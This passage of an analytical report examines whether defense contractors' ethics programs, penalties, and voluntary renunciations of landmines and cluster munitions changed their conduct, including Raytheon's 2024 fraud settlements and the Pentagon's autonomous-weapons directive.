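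More seriously, the lists for the six years contain 182 different companies, so many of the "before" and "after" pairs almost certainly compare two different companies, which the test is not meant to do. The later window also starts too early. POGO works largely from Justice Department press releases, which come out when a case ends, and the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on Contracting Fraud* (2011) says that convictions generally come many years after the misconduct. A good share of the cases POGO logged in 2010 and 2011 must therefore concern misconduct from before the rule existed.

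The ethics scores look doubtful too. Patrignani found that only 29 of the top 100 had ethics training in 2008. But when GAO surveyed the 57 largest Pentagon contractors at about that time, 51 said they trained employees on Pentagon contracts and 55 said they had ethics programs. The two groups must overlap heavily, since a company with more than $500 million in Pentagon contracts is one of the government's biggest suppliers. Either many companies told GAO something untrue, or Patrignani's sources missed existing programs until the rule made companies document them. The second seems more likely. If so, much of the increase from 18 to 78 came from added paperwork, and the thesis mostly compares companies that already had programs with similar companies that still had them. It would be weak evidence of what happens when a company without a program adopts one.

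Patrignani covered all federal contractors, including drug distributors and builders, so the result isn't specific to arms makers either.

### What a count of offenses measures

A rule requiring contractors to report their own offenses can raise the official count even as it reduces misconduct. Suppose contractors commit 100 offenses a year and the government learns of 20. The rule then cuts offenses to 70 a year and brings half of them to light. The official count rises by 75 percent, from 20 to 35, although actual offenses have fallen by 30 percent.

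Patrignani's thesis is open to this objection, which favors the programs. The count would have stayed flat after 2008 if nothing changed, but also if offenses fell and disclosure rose by similar amounts. Offenses could also have risen while the count stayed flat, because a company that stops looking for misconduct finds less to report.

Patrignani checked what contractors disclosed in FAPIIS, a federal database where they must state whether they have had misconduct cases in the past five years. Of the top 100 contractors that had known instances of misconduct after 2010, 45 percent had reported none of them there. FAPIIS is separate from the duty to report offenses to an inspector general, so this figure doesn't directly measure compliance with that duty. It is still a poor sign, because the cases were already public and contractors had little to lose by admitting them.

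Fraud counts also depend on which investigators' cases are included. The Pentagon's 2011 report covered about ten years and found 64 criminal and 326 civil fraud cases against its contractors. Its next report covered only 2013 to 2017. Aftergood (2019), in *Defense Contracting Fraud*, gives the report's totals as 1,059 criminal cases, with 1,087 convicted defendants, and 443 civil cases. The later report included cases from the criminal investigators of the Navy and Air Force, and the earlier one apparently didn't, so the higher totals don't necessarily show that fraud increased.

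The Department of Defense acknowledged in 2011 that its data were poor. The Justice Department's case system did not mark which defendants were government contractors. It filed cases by lead charge, so a bid-rigging or bribery case might not show up as fraud. It also listed companies without the identifying numbers used in the contract database. The Pentagon gave up on matching one company, listed only as "Beck", because the contract database held Beck Electric Supply, Beck Bus Transportation, Beck Engineering and half a dozen others.

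POGO's database is easier to use, but its coverage has changed over time. It began with 43 companies and 402 instances. POGO's *COVID and Contractor Misconduct*, an update for fiscal year 2020, lists 251 companies, 2,921 instances (414 of them still pending) and $162 billion in penalties. Each year the group adds companies that have newly entered the top 100 and keeps the old ones, so the total can only grow. Johnson & Johnson was added because of its coronavirus vaccine, which raised the total by more than $12 billion in penalties. POGO says that it doesn't claim to have found every instance and that its figures may be too low, because companies often keep the terms of settlements private.

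The database also covers much more than fraud. Labor and environmental violations make up 40 percent of the resolved instances and criminal cases less than 7 percent, according to POGO's *Big Pharma, Oil Dominate List of Federal Contractors Most Penalized for Misconduct*. Washington Technology's *Contractor watchdog updates misconduct database* (2008) described a version in which Lockheed Martin ranked first, with 48 alleged instances since 1995, and Exxon Mobil second, with 37. Contractors disliked the list, and Scott Amey, POGO's general counsel, conceded part of their complaint when he told Federal News Radio's Kubota that Lockheed had the most instances but also won the most contract money every year.

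The biggest difficulty in judging ethics programs is that companies often adopt their best ones because the government caught them in misconduct. When the Pentagon catches a contractor, it can sign an administrative agreement instead of barring the company from new work, and these agreements usually require a code of conduct, ethics training and independent oversight. A researcher who compared contractors at a single moment could therefore easily find that the ones with elaborate programs had worse records, even if every program worked.

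### Fines, and a week of contracts

In *Fraud in the DoD* (2019), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, McLaughlin and Rowe asked whether penalties deter fraud. Both were special agents of the Air Force Office of Special Investigations. Using POGO's data, they counted 511 fraud cases and $13.5 billion in penalties at 96 defense contractors between 1995 and 2018.

Lockheed Martin, one of the ten largest defense contractors, paid $767.5 million in penalties across 86 instances from 1995 to 2018. The Pentagon awarded it $40.55 billion in contracts in fiscal year 2018 alone, so 24 years of penalties came to 1.9 percent of one year's contracts, or about a week's worth.

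The ratio compares penalties spread over 24 years with a single year's revenue, not profit. If Lockheed kept ten cents of each contract dollar, a round number for illustration, the penalties would equal 19 percent of one year's profit and less than 1 percent of the profit from 24 years at that volume. The 86 instances also seem to be POGO's total for misconduct of every kind, although the thesis labels them all fraud. These corrections don't change the picture much. An archived copy of POGO's *Federal Contractor Misconduct Database* shows $606 million in penalties against $34.4 billion of contracts in fiscal year 2010, or 1.8 percent, so the proportion barely changed in eight years.

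Whether a penalty deters misconduct depends on how it compares with the gain from the offense and on the chance of getting caught. McLaughlin and Rowe ran regressions on 1,021 company-years from 2012 to 2017 to test whether companies that paid larger fines were less likely to commit fraud in the same year or up to five years later. They found little or no relationship and suggested that the Pentagon should raise fines or try something else.

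The result is much less reliable than it sounds. The data contain 213 company-years with fraud and 808 without, so the average of the fraud variable should be about 0.21. The reported average is 0.784, close to the share *without* fraud, which suggests that the variable is coded backwards. That would also explain why fines and fraud move in opposite directions in the simplest regressions. A company usually pays a fine because it has a fraud case, so the two should rise together in the same year.

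The paper also calls the effect of fines negligible because it is tiny per dollar, but any effect of a single dollar would be tiny. In its preferred estimate, a $100 million fine goes with a change of about seven percentage points in the chance of fraud, with a margin of error of about thirteen points either way. The data are therefore consistent with fines having a substantial effect or none. The regressions also included no variables for ethics programs.

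*Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999, *Journal of Political Economy*) is the strongest study of penalties. It examined how contractors' share prices responded to press reports of investigations, indictments or suspensions for procurement fraud. According to McLaughlin and Rowe's summary, it covered 249 cases of alleged fraud at 98 companies between 1983 and 1995, and 396 press reports. Share prices fell on average, but significantly less for the top 100 defense contractors, even after controlling for company size, the kind of fraud and previous offenses. Contractors outside the top 100 lost market value and then government revenue, and they lost more the more they depended on government work. Both losses were negligible for the top 100.

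Karpoff and colleagues attribute this to influence. Put more simply, investors expected the Pentagon to keep buying from companies it couldn't replace, and later revenue figures proved them right. But the big contractors were also the ones that had signed the Defense Industry Initiative and built ethics programs, and officials may have treated them more gently for that reason. Share prices can't distinguish between the two explanations. The data also end in 1995, before the mergers that left the Pentagon with even fewer suppliers.

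More recent work on contracts had a similar result. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, studied companies that whistleblowers had accused under the False Claims Act. The government kept buying most of what it had bought from them, but changed the contract terms to monitor their work more closely.

Suspension and debarment are rare for big firms. In Patrignani's data, 62.6 percent of outcomes were settlements and 1.2 percent were suspensions or debarments. The Pentagon's report on 2013 to 2017 named nine suspended or debarred companies. In the same years, the Pentagon signed contracts worth more than $334 billion with companies that had a fraud indictment, fine, conviction or settlement. That total includes every contract with such a company, even those without fraud, so it does not support McLaughlin and Rowe's claim that fraud "permeated" those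 contracts.

If Karpoff and colleagues are right, the heaviest penalties fall on smaller contractors, even though the 2008 rule exempts small businesses from having a full internal control system. The companies with the most elaborate ethics programs would then face the lightest penalties if those programs fail.

### Ethics programs in other industries

Employee surveys avoid some of these problems because employees can confidentially report misconduct that never reached a prosecutor. The Ethics Resource Center, which had counted contractors' codes for the Packard Commission, surveyed American workers for years. The share who said they had seen misconduct at work in the previous year fell from 55 percent in 2007 to 41 percent in 2013. Companies were expanding ethics programs throughout that time, but so were regulators, and there was a deep recession in the middle, so the decline can't all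 be credited to the programs.

Muel Kaptein, in *The Effectiveness of Ethics Programs* (2015), surveyed about 5,000 American workers on which parts of an ethics program their employer had and how much unethical behavior they saw. Workers at organizations with programs saw less, and each additional part was associated with a further drop, except for screening people before hiring them, which made no difference. Linda Treviño, Gary Weaver and colleagues, in *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (1999), surveyed more than 10,000 employees of six large companies. They found that the formal parts of a program mattered less than whether the company followed up on reports, whether managers treated people fairly, and whether leaders seemed to care. The most damaging factor was employees' belief that the program existed to protect top management from blame.

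US sentencing rules give defense contractors an incentive to have an ethics program, so employees who suspect that the annual training exists to protect the company legally may be right.

The evidence on hotlines is fairly favorable. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records from a company that runs hotlines for others. Businesses whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements, so here again more reported problems can go with better conduct. This suggests that a rise in hotline calls often means employees trust the system, though most executives would read it as bad news.

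Some of the evidence is unfavorable. Marie McKendall and colleagues (2002), in *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality*, compared the ethics programs of about a hundred large firms with their workplace safety violations and found that the programs did not reduce violations. Official violations and employees' impressions are different measures with different biases. Employees who like the company may overlook misconduct and remember the training fondly, while inspectors miss violations they don't look for.

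All of these studies concern programs inside one company. The Defense Industry Initiative was also a pact between companies, and the best comparison for that is the chemical industry. After the gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Canadian chemical producers started Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution. In 1988 the main American chemical trade association began requiring its members to adopt the codes. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions data that federal law requires plants to publish, which gave them a measure of conduct that did not depend on company ethics offices.

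In King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, members did not reduce pollution faster than non-members, and if anything they were slower. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox concluded that industries struggle to make self-regulation work without explicit penalties, because poor performers can join and benefit from the program's reputation without improving. The Defense Industry Initiative also had no penalties.

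In later work on the same program, with better controls, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that plants of member companies released about 16 percent *more* toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. In a companion study the same year, they found that membership cut industrial accidents by about two-thirds. The obvious explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while emissions drift over people who have no dealings with the company. So the codes seem to have helped companies do something they already had reasons to do.

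Outside enforcement affects whether companies keep promises to police themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) tracked US plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see whether they kept such promises. Plants were more likely to do so when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely when they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record to begin with. This suggests that ethics programs are least likely to work at the contractors that need them most, those with poor records.

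### Raytheon, 2012 to 2026

The largest recent case began after the compulsory rules on codes, training, hotlines and disclosure were in place. In October 2024 Raytheon, a subsidiary of the US prime contractor RTX, agreed to pay over $950 million to settle charges of fraud, bribery and breaking export law. The company had by then been under those rules for nearly 16 years, and the conduct at the center of the criminal cases ran from 2012 to 2018.

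The Justice Department's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing* reports Raytheon's admission that its employees gave the Pentagon false cost information while negotiating two contracts, one for Patriot missile systems and one to run a radar. The Pentagon overpaid by more than $111 million. Raytheon also admitted that between about 2012 and 2016 it bribed a senior officer of Qatar's air force through sham subcontracts for air defense studies, then left the payments out of its export license applications. Most contractors' codes left out defective pricing in 1985, and Lockheed had already disguised payments for a foreign sale in the 1970s.

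A civil settlement of $428 million, the second largest for procurement fraud under the False Claims Act, covered untruthful pricing on many more contracts from 2009 to 2020. It also resolved a lawsuit by Karen Atesoglu, a former Raytheon employee, who received $4.2 million.

The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024) in the pricing case comes close to an official verdict on Raytheon's ethics program. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges but don't pursue them as long as the company keeps its promises. Raytheon got no credit for voluntary disclosure because it had not come forward in time. Prosecutors required an outside monitor for three years on the ground that the company had not fully implemented or tested its improved compliance controls.

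Raytheon's fine was based on a culpability score, which started at the standard five points. The company gained five more because the business unit had at least 5,000 employees and tolerance of the offense among people with substantial authority was "pervasive". It lost two for cooperating. The total of eight set a multiplier of 1.6 to 3.2 on a base fine of $111 million, for a range of $178 million to $356 million. Raytheon did not receive the three-point reduction for an effective ethics program, which would have lowered the bottom of the range by $67 million. The final penalty was $147 million, after a 25 percent discount for cooperation and for corrective steps that included firing the responsible employees who still worked there and running an awareness campaign on honest pricing.

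Raytheon gained about $111 million from the two pricing schemes, then had to give it back and pay the $147 million on top. A company that could foresee this outcome would expect to lose money only if it put the chance of getting caught above about 43 percent (111 divided by 258). That estimate leaves out lawyers, monitors, the civil penalties and the risk of prison for individuals, all of which lower the break-even chance. It also assumes that somebody at Raytheon was calculating, but a manager under pressure to hit a profit target often doesn't think about penalties that may come years later.

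The same company also provides evidence for the other side. In 2024 RTX agreed to pay the State Department $200 million over unauthorized exports, some of them classified, according to Defense Daily's *RTX To Pay U.S. Government $200 Million To Resolve Alleged Export Violations*. RTX had reported the violations itself, and the State Department suspended half of the penalty on condition that the company spend it on compliance. A disclosure system is supposed to produce cases like this one, but the penalty still counts toward the company's misconduct record, as the bribery does. However, when Raytheon signed an earlier agreement with the State Department over export violations in 2013, its employees were concealing the Qatari bribes from the same department.

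The settlements relied on supervision rather than trust, and Jaeger, writing in Compliance Week, counted four separate compliance monitorships. While the agreement lasts, Raytheon must report to prosecutors any evidence or allegation of fraud involving the company, a lower threshold than the "credible evidence" in the general rule. When it ends, Raytheon's president, RTX's chief executive and both companies' compliance chiefs must certify that Raytheon met its obligations, and a false certification is a crime.

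Justice officials also sent Raytheon's admissions to the Pentagon so that the government could consider suspending or debarring the company. Two years later Navy officials agreed that a severe punishment was "not necessary" (Thompson, *Pentagon Pete Busted Handing $400M to Fraud Firm*, 2026). About a month after that, the Pentagon extended a Raytheon radar maintenance contract for two years, without competition, for up to $394 million (Raw Story, *Hegseth's Pentagon hands massive no-bid deal to firm that admitted defrauding military*, 2026). Both outlets are hostile to the administration, and the extension may have an innocent explanation, since the company that knows a radar is often the only one able to maintain it. But Karpoff and colleagues gave the same reason 27 years earlier for expecting light treatment of big contractors, and Raytheon's case matches what they expected.

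### What carries over to weapons

Almost all of this evidence concerns billing, bribery and paperwork. None of the studies of contractors measured whether a company declined to build something, limited how a customer could use a weapon, or was honest about how well a targeting system works. We therefore can't tell from the programs' effect on fraud whether an AI principle changes a design. Even if the programs did nothing about fraud, a company's engineers might take a rule about targeting more seriously than its salespeople take a rule about gifts.

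The chemical industry is a closer parallel than procurement fraud, because the people who breathe the emissions, like the people near a missile's target, are not party to the sale. There, a code without penalties did not reduce the harm, and companies improved only where the harm also fell on them. An autonomous weapon that hits the wrong ship hurts its maker much less than an explosion hurts a chemical plant, though a weapon that attacks the customer's own troops would hurt its maker more. Contractors' principles will therefore probably do more for reliability than for restraint.

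King and Lenox could test the chemical companies' promises only because the law made each plant publish its emissions. No similar law exists for autonomous weapons, and secrecy makes one hard to imagine. Without such a law, a study of whether AI principles change conduct would have to rely on what companies say about themselves, which was the problem with Patrignani's ethics scores.

The Raytheon record does suggest that false-claims suits over contract requirements are one way a technical promise could become enforceable. In a later case, Raytheon and the company that had bought its cybersecurity business agreed to pay $8.4 million over allegations that Raytheon had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in Pentagon contracts, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M to Resolve False Claims*. A former employee had again filed the suit,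 and received about $1.5 million, according to AFOSI's *Price of Fraud*. In September 2026, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay just over $2 million over similar allegations, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims*.

These sums are small. But the requirements were enforceable because they were terms of the contract, even though they were engineering standards that an outsider would find hard to check. A company that bills the government while breaking such a term may be making a false claim, and an engineer who knows about it can sue and keep a share of any money recovered. A safeguard on an autonomous weapon could be enforced in the same way if the government wanted it enough to write it into the contract. An engineer cannot sue over a principle that appears only on a company's website.

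## When arms makers gave up a weapon or a customer

Before there were AI principles, campaigners asked arms makers to stop making or selling legal products. Some agreed, but they usually gave up work that had already ended or was about to, and it is hard to find one that turned away a large customer whose orders the government still allowed.

### Antipersonnel mines

In 1996 American companies could lawfully make antipersonnel mines, and no treaty banned them. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) describes the advocacy group's attempt to get companies to renounce mine production. The group identified 47 US companies that had helped make mines, more than twice as many as the Pentagon had acknowledged. Much of the evidence came from invoices made public in a lawsuit against Accudyne, which assembled mines in Wisconsin.

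Most of the 47 made only parts. The Pentagon would hire one large contractor, which bought components from many others, and final assembly often took place in government-owned plants. A resistor maker could therefore be surprised to find itself on the list, and many companies denied involvement until they saw the invoices.

Human Rights Watch warned each company by letter that a coalition of more than a hundred organizations would publicize the names and call on shareholders to act. Seventeen companies renounced any future part in making mines, 17 declined in writing, and 13 did not reply.

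Motorola acted first, after a film shot in 1995 showed a Khmer Rouge guerrilla in Cambodia opening a Chinese mine that contained a Motorola chip. The company began an internal investigation, and in May 1996 Human Rights Watch told it that American mines seemed to contain its parts too. An audit confirmed this. In July Motorola promised to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling parts intended for antipersonnel mines, and it sent its plants a forty-page manual on the new policy. Several smaller companies then adopted the same wording. No law had changed and Motorola had lost no orders, so embarrassment and conscience are the most likely motives, though the sales at stake must have been tiny for a company its size.

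In August 1996 Dyno Nobel, an explosives maker in Utah, reserved the right to supply mine parts again in unforeseeable circumstances. Norwegian journalists then asked their government, which held a majority stake in the parent company and had banned mine production at home, whether it would let an American subsidiary get around the ban. Within days, under pressure from its owner, Dyno Nobel ruled out making the parts at all.

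The companies that refused gave a range of reasons. The contract figures below, from Pentagon data, include antitank mines.

| Company | Answer to Human Rights Watch | Landmine contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alliant Techsystems | Its mines had not contributed to the world's landmine problem | $336 million, 1985–95 |
| Lockheed Martin | It was not a mine producer and never had been | $53 million, 1985–90 |
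| Quantic Industries | Such decisions are political | $1.3 million, 1987 |
| General Electric | It knew of no "current direct sales" to mine makers | $0.7 million, 1989–92 |
| Raytheon | It generally does not renounce lines of business, even ones it has left | Not given |
| Vishay | It cannot control what customers do with standard parts | Not given |

General Electric's careful answer to Human Rights Watch did not address its past sales. An Italian mine maker had told the group that General Electric subsidiaries supplied it with plastic and rubber from 1979 to 1993, enough for 1.6 million antipersonnel mines. The group's letter went to General Electric's chief executive, Jack Welch, who had been the first chair of the Defense Industry Initiative's steering committee. The initiative's principles did not cover the question the group asked him.

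Money explains only some of the refusals to renounce mine work. Alliant had won the most mine contracts and was the only company to lobby vigorously against a US moratorium on mine exports, which it said could cost American producers $500 million to $650 million. But Hughes Aircraft renounced the work after winning $59 million in mine contracts, while Raytheon refused even though it had already sold the transistor business at issue. Raytheon seems to have objected to the promise itself, perhaps because renouncing one legal product would lead to requests to renounce others.

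Some companies listed as renouncing mines differed from those left off only in agreeing to be named. AAI, a Maryland contractor, wrote that it did not make mines or intend to, but asked the campaigners not to list it. Hughes said much the same about its intentions and allowed them to list it.

Most companies gave up little business by making these promises, because the last large contracts had ended in 1996 and the Pentagon had no plans to buy antipersonnel mines until at least fiscal year 2005. Plastic Products, a small Minnesota firm, was one of the few to give up current work. Its president wrote that it would stop molding mine parts for Accudyne and return the tooling. When the campaigners wrote again to 27 holdouts in April 2000, only Quantic changed its position, according to Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*. American production had not resumed, so neither the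 holdouts nor the companies that had renounced mines were making them. The campaign changed some companies' stated policies, but production had stopped because the Pentagon wasn't ordering mines.

### Textron and the cluster bomb

A cluster munition scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many don't go off on landing and can kill civilians for years afterwards. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the weapons for its members. It now has 124 member countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026), but the United States has never joined.

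Textron, a Rhode Island conglomerate that also makes Cessna aircraft, was the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions. It gave up its Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an air-dropped relative of the BONUS shell that found its own targets, so the case is unusually relevant to the argument over AI. But campaigners objected to the weapon for other reasons, chiefly the unexploded submunitions.

The US government stopped buying cluster munitions long before Textron stopped making them. It last budgeted money for new ones in 2007, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, and after that American factories made them only for foreign orders. US export rules required a failure rate below 1 percent and barred buyers from using the weapons where civilians were known to be present.

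*Statement during the Open Society Foundations' Event* (Wareham 2016) gives the campaigners' chronology of how Textron came to stop making cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch had been talking to the company since about 2006. After the treaty banning the weapons, PAX led a drive to persuade banks and funds to sell their shares in producers. From April 2015 researchers found that the Saudi-led coalition was using cluster munitions in Yemen, including Textron's, sometimes in civilian areas and with more duds than the rules allowed. Protesters gathered outside Textron's headquarters, and in April 2016 police arrested three who had chained themselves to the doors. At the end of May the White House suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. In June the House of Representatives rejected, by 216 votes to 204, a proposal to write the suspension into law. Textron announced its decision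 on August 30.

Textron gave commercial reasons for its decision to stop making cluster bombs. Its *Form 8-K* (2016), a filing for investors, cites "reduced orders" and says that sales depended on foreign customers and needed approval from both the executive branch and Congress, which the "current political environment" had made hard to get. AFP's *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016) reports that a spokesman defended the weapon as reliable and lawful. Textron expected charges of $110 million to $140 million, but these covered a wider restructuring that included an unrelated industrial division, so they don't show what leaving cluster bombs cost.

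Campaigners credited investors as well. The main evidence is a note, quoted in *Success for Cluster Munitions Divestment* (Conn, 2016), in which an analyst wrote that the weapon had limited who could own Textron's shares and that dropping it could open them to "most of Europe". The analyst was writing after the announcement, however, and presented this as a benefit other investors might overlook. The exclusions probably shrank the pool of shareholders, but the note doesn't show whether that influenced the board. PAX counted 49 financial institutions that still had $12.4 billion invested in or lent to Textron that year, across all its businesses.

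The timing suggests that US policy was the immediate cause. Textron had continued production through eight years of the treaty and seven of the divestment campaign, then announced it would stop three months after the Saudi suspension. The defense analyst Byron Callan cited the suspension on the day of the announcement, according to Defense Daily's *Textron to Take Restructuring Charge, Stop Production of Sensor Fuzed Weapon* (2016). He expected demand for a similar weapon to continue and named a Raytheon bomb as a possible substitute.

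The treaty and the campaigners still mattered, but less directly. Each country that joined was one fewer possible buyer, and the evidence from Yemen put pressure on the White House. At a celebration of the result, Wareham called the treaty crucial "even if Textron will never admit it". The dates support the more modest claim that campaigners helped to persuade the government, whose decision then removed an important customer.

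Singapore offers better evidence that stigma can work without a change in the law. In November 2015 ST Engineering, the country's only producer of cluster munitions, announced that it had stopped making them, although Singapore had not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions (Human Rights Watch, 2016). When PAX later asked the company about autonomous weapons, it promised to obey the law. It had gone further than the law required at least once, but without its order book we can't tell how much business it gave up.

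### Northrop Grumman's list

Orbital ATK, which made a key component of Textron's weapon, also stopped after its last delivery in 2016. Northrop Grumman later bought the company and inherited a government contract to test how stored cluster munitions were aging. In January 2021 Northrop's chief executive, Kathy Warden, said the company would give up the contract by the end of the year.

According to Defense One's *Northrop Grumman Says It Will Walk Away From Cluster Bomb Contract* (2021), chief executive Kathy Warden cited investors' concerns and "potential human rights implications" as reasons for the decision. She also called the work "just one small contract" and expected no significant changes to what Northrop sold. The decision removed no cluster bombs from the American stockpile, and someone has to test them for as long as the US keeps them.

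Investor pressure is easier to establish here than at Textron, because Warden mentioned it herself and the order of events fits. Northrop adopted a human rights policy in 2013. In January 2019 shareholders filed a resolution asking how the company put it into practice, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shareholder resolution filed at Northrop Grumman* (2019). More proposals followed, and Northrop revised its disclosures. In a letter published by the SEC (2021), shareholders complained that the revised disclosures still did not identify the harm Northrop's high-risk products might do.

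Northrop Grumman's *Human Rights Policy*, as it stood in April 2024, goes further than most. Where the risks of a deal are unacceptable, Northrop "will decline the opportunity regardless whether it is legally permissible". It also states that the company does not make or sell:

- cluster munitions, as the 2008 treaty defines them
- antipersonnel mines, as the 1997 mine ban treaty defines them
- biological or chemical weapons
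- white phosphorus weapons

Biological and chemical weapons were already illegal. The entries on mines and cluster munitions do add restrictions, since the United States has not joined the treaties on either, and no treaty bans white phosphorus weapons outright. The list omits autonomous weapons, and contractors that address them mostly do so in separate AI policies.

The wording gives Northrop a lot of discretion. "Does not manufacture or sell" describes the present, whereas the campaigners of 1996 wanted a promise about the future. The policy doesn't define an unacceptable risk or give an example of a sale that Northrop refused. A board committee and a working group led by the general counsel oversee it, and audits are optional. Northrop could delete an entry without outside approval.

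Orbital ATK was the successor to Alliant Techsystems, the biggest winner of mine contracts and one of the companies that refused to renounce mines in 1996. Northrop's policy came to cover that business only after the American market for mines had disappeared.

The market for cluster munitions is coming back. In 2017 the Trump administration dropped the requirement that US forces use only cluster munitions with a failure rate of 1 percent or less. The Pentagon has since signed a deal worth at least $210 million with an Israeli state-owned manufacturer for a new cluster shell, the XM1208, according to media reports cited in Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026). In November 2025 the Army began looking for companies that could make up to 30,000 of the shells a year, according to Army Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30,000 155mm cluster shells per year*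 (2025). The Army wants that capacity in the United States, Responsible Statecraft reports.

Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) found signs that the United States was planning new production of cluster munitions, but no evidence that it had started. If production goes ahead, Northrop could lose orders for the first time because of its decision to exclude them. The effect on the Army may be small, because its survey noted that several manufacturers could produce the shell. Shareholder campaigns have even less effect on a state-owned supplier.

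### Yemen and the argument from export licenses

Cluster munitions were a minority of the weapons that the Saudi-led coalition used in Yemen, and the makers of the other weapons kept selling. In August 2017 a Raytheon guided bomb hit houses in a residential district of Sana'a, killing 16 civilians and injuring 17, according to Amnesty International's *Outsourcing Responsibility* (2019). When Amnesty asked Raytheon what it had done about the strike, the company replied that legal constraints and customer relations kept it from discussing products or customers. It added that the State Department, the Pentagon and Congress consider human rights when they review exports.

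In September and October 2018 Amnesty International sent 22 arms makers 12 questions about how they assessed and addressed the risk that customers would misuse their products. Airbus, BAE Systems, Leonardo, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, Rolls-Royce, Saab and Thales replied, but none tried to answer the specific questions. The other 14 did not reply, including Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman, which had adopted its human rights policy five years earlier.

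Those eight companies received follow-up questions in November about whether they would stop supplying a force that kept misusing their equipment, even if their government still allowed the sales, and whether they had ever done so. Only Saab, Thales and BAE answered, and none gave an example.

Most companies that replied argued that a company meets its responsibility by obeying export law. Rolls-Royce, answering a journalist's question about sales to the Philippines, said that governments, not individual companies, decide which markets are acceptable. Roger Carr, BAE's chairman, told activist shareholders in 2016 that BAE would stop selling to Saudi Arabia when the British government told it to.

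This argument has considerable merit, because governments have intelligence that companies lack, and a contractor that cut off an ally during a war would be conducting its own foreign policy. Thales added that it has no control over equipment after delivery, and that a customer would see any attempt at control as a breach of sovereignty.

But a license permits a sale without requiring it. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights as well as comply with national law. The principles are not binding, but Thales told Amnesty International that it was committed to them, and Northrop's policy cites them as guidance.

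BAE's own rules also undercut the argument that a government license settles whether a sale is acceptable. In its trading policy, the company tells employees to ask whether a product's use can "reasonably be expected to violate civil liberties or human rights", and it requires senior managers to approve risky sales. Yet on Saudi Arabia, BAE pointed to the British government's approval and oversight.

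Companies also try to influence the governments they defer to. After Germany suspended arms sales to Saudi Arabia over the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, Airbus chief executive Tom Enders accused the German government of "moral superelevation", and the head of Leonardo also criticized the suspension. They were entitled to object, but a company that lobbies over who may buy its weapons can't easily present that decision as entirely the government's.

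Thales is right about bombs, which a supplier can't recall, but combat aircraft need parts and maintenance for years. Britain's £4.43 billion deal to supply Saudi Arabia with 72 Typhoons included training and spares and was meant to last 11 years, and Rolls-Royce had a contract to support the engines of Saudi Tornados. Saab acknowledged that such relationships give a supplier leverage, though it cited no case of using that leverage. Software suppliers may have more leverage. In 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military customer.

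Amnesty International cites the drug industry as proof that suppliers can control how customers use their products. More than 50 healthcare companies have acted to keep their drugs out of executions, for example by refusing to sell to prisons, restricting wholesalers and auditing compliance. Supplies to American prisons dried up, although some states switched to other drugs or methods, or hid their sources. The comparison shows that such controls are practical, but it is weaker evidence that arms makers would want them. Executions were a negligible market for drug companies, while BAE's Saudi business employed 6,100 people.

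The group concluded from the replies that the companies were failing to carry out adequate checks. That goes a little too far, because the group could not measure how the policies worked in practice, and a company that had refused a sale might be bound by confidentiality. Still, an anonymous example would have helped any of the companies, and none gave one.

Governments interrupted some sales. Besides Germany's suspension, the new Biden administration reportedly froze several deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in January 2021, the same week that Northrop gave up its testing contract. According to Defense One, Raytheon's chief executive expected to lose a $500 million sale of smart bombs to Saudi Arabia that the Trump administration had reportedly approved.

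Textron and Raytheon sold bombs to the same customer for the same war, and some of the same human rights groups presented evidence that both companies' bombs had killed civilians. Textron stopped after Washington blocked exports of its weapon, while Raytheon kept selling with Washington's approval. A treaty had also stigmatized Textron's weapon but not Raytheon's, which probably made it easier for the White House to act. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of the treaty from that of the export decision.

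## Government rules on autonomous weapons and industry's part in writing them, 2012 to 2023

American arms makers that defer to their government on autonomous weapons defer mainly to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the department published a revision in January 2023. Pentagon officials wrote both versions. Scharre (2023), who led the working group behind the first version and later joined the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared the two. Technology companies played a much larger part in writing the Pentagon's AI principles, which an advisory board drafted in 2019.

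### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that a person watches and can stop still counts as autonomous if it doesn't need that person in order to fire. The 2012 text had "a human operator", but the change makes no difference because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

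A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It can still find, track and rank possible targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than every tank of a certain model.

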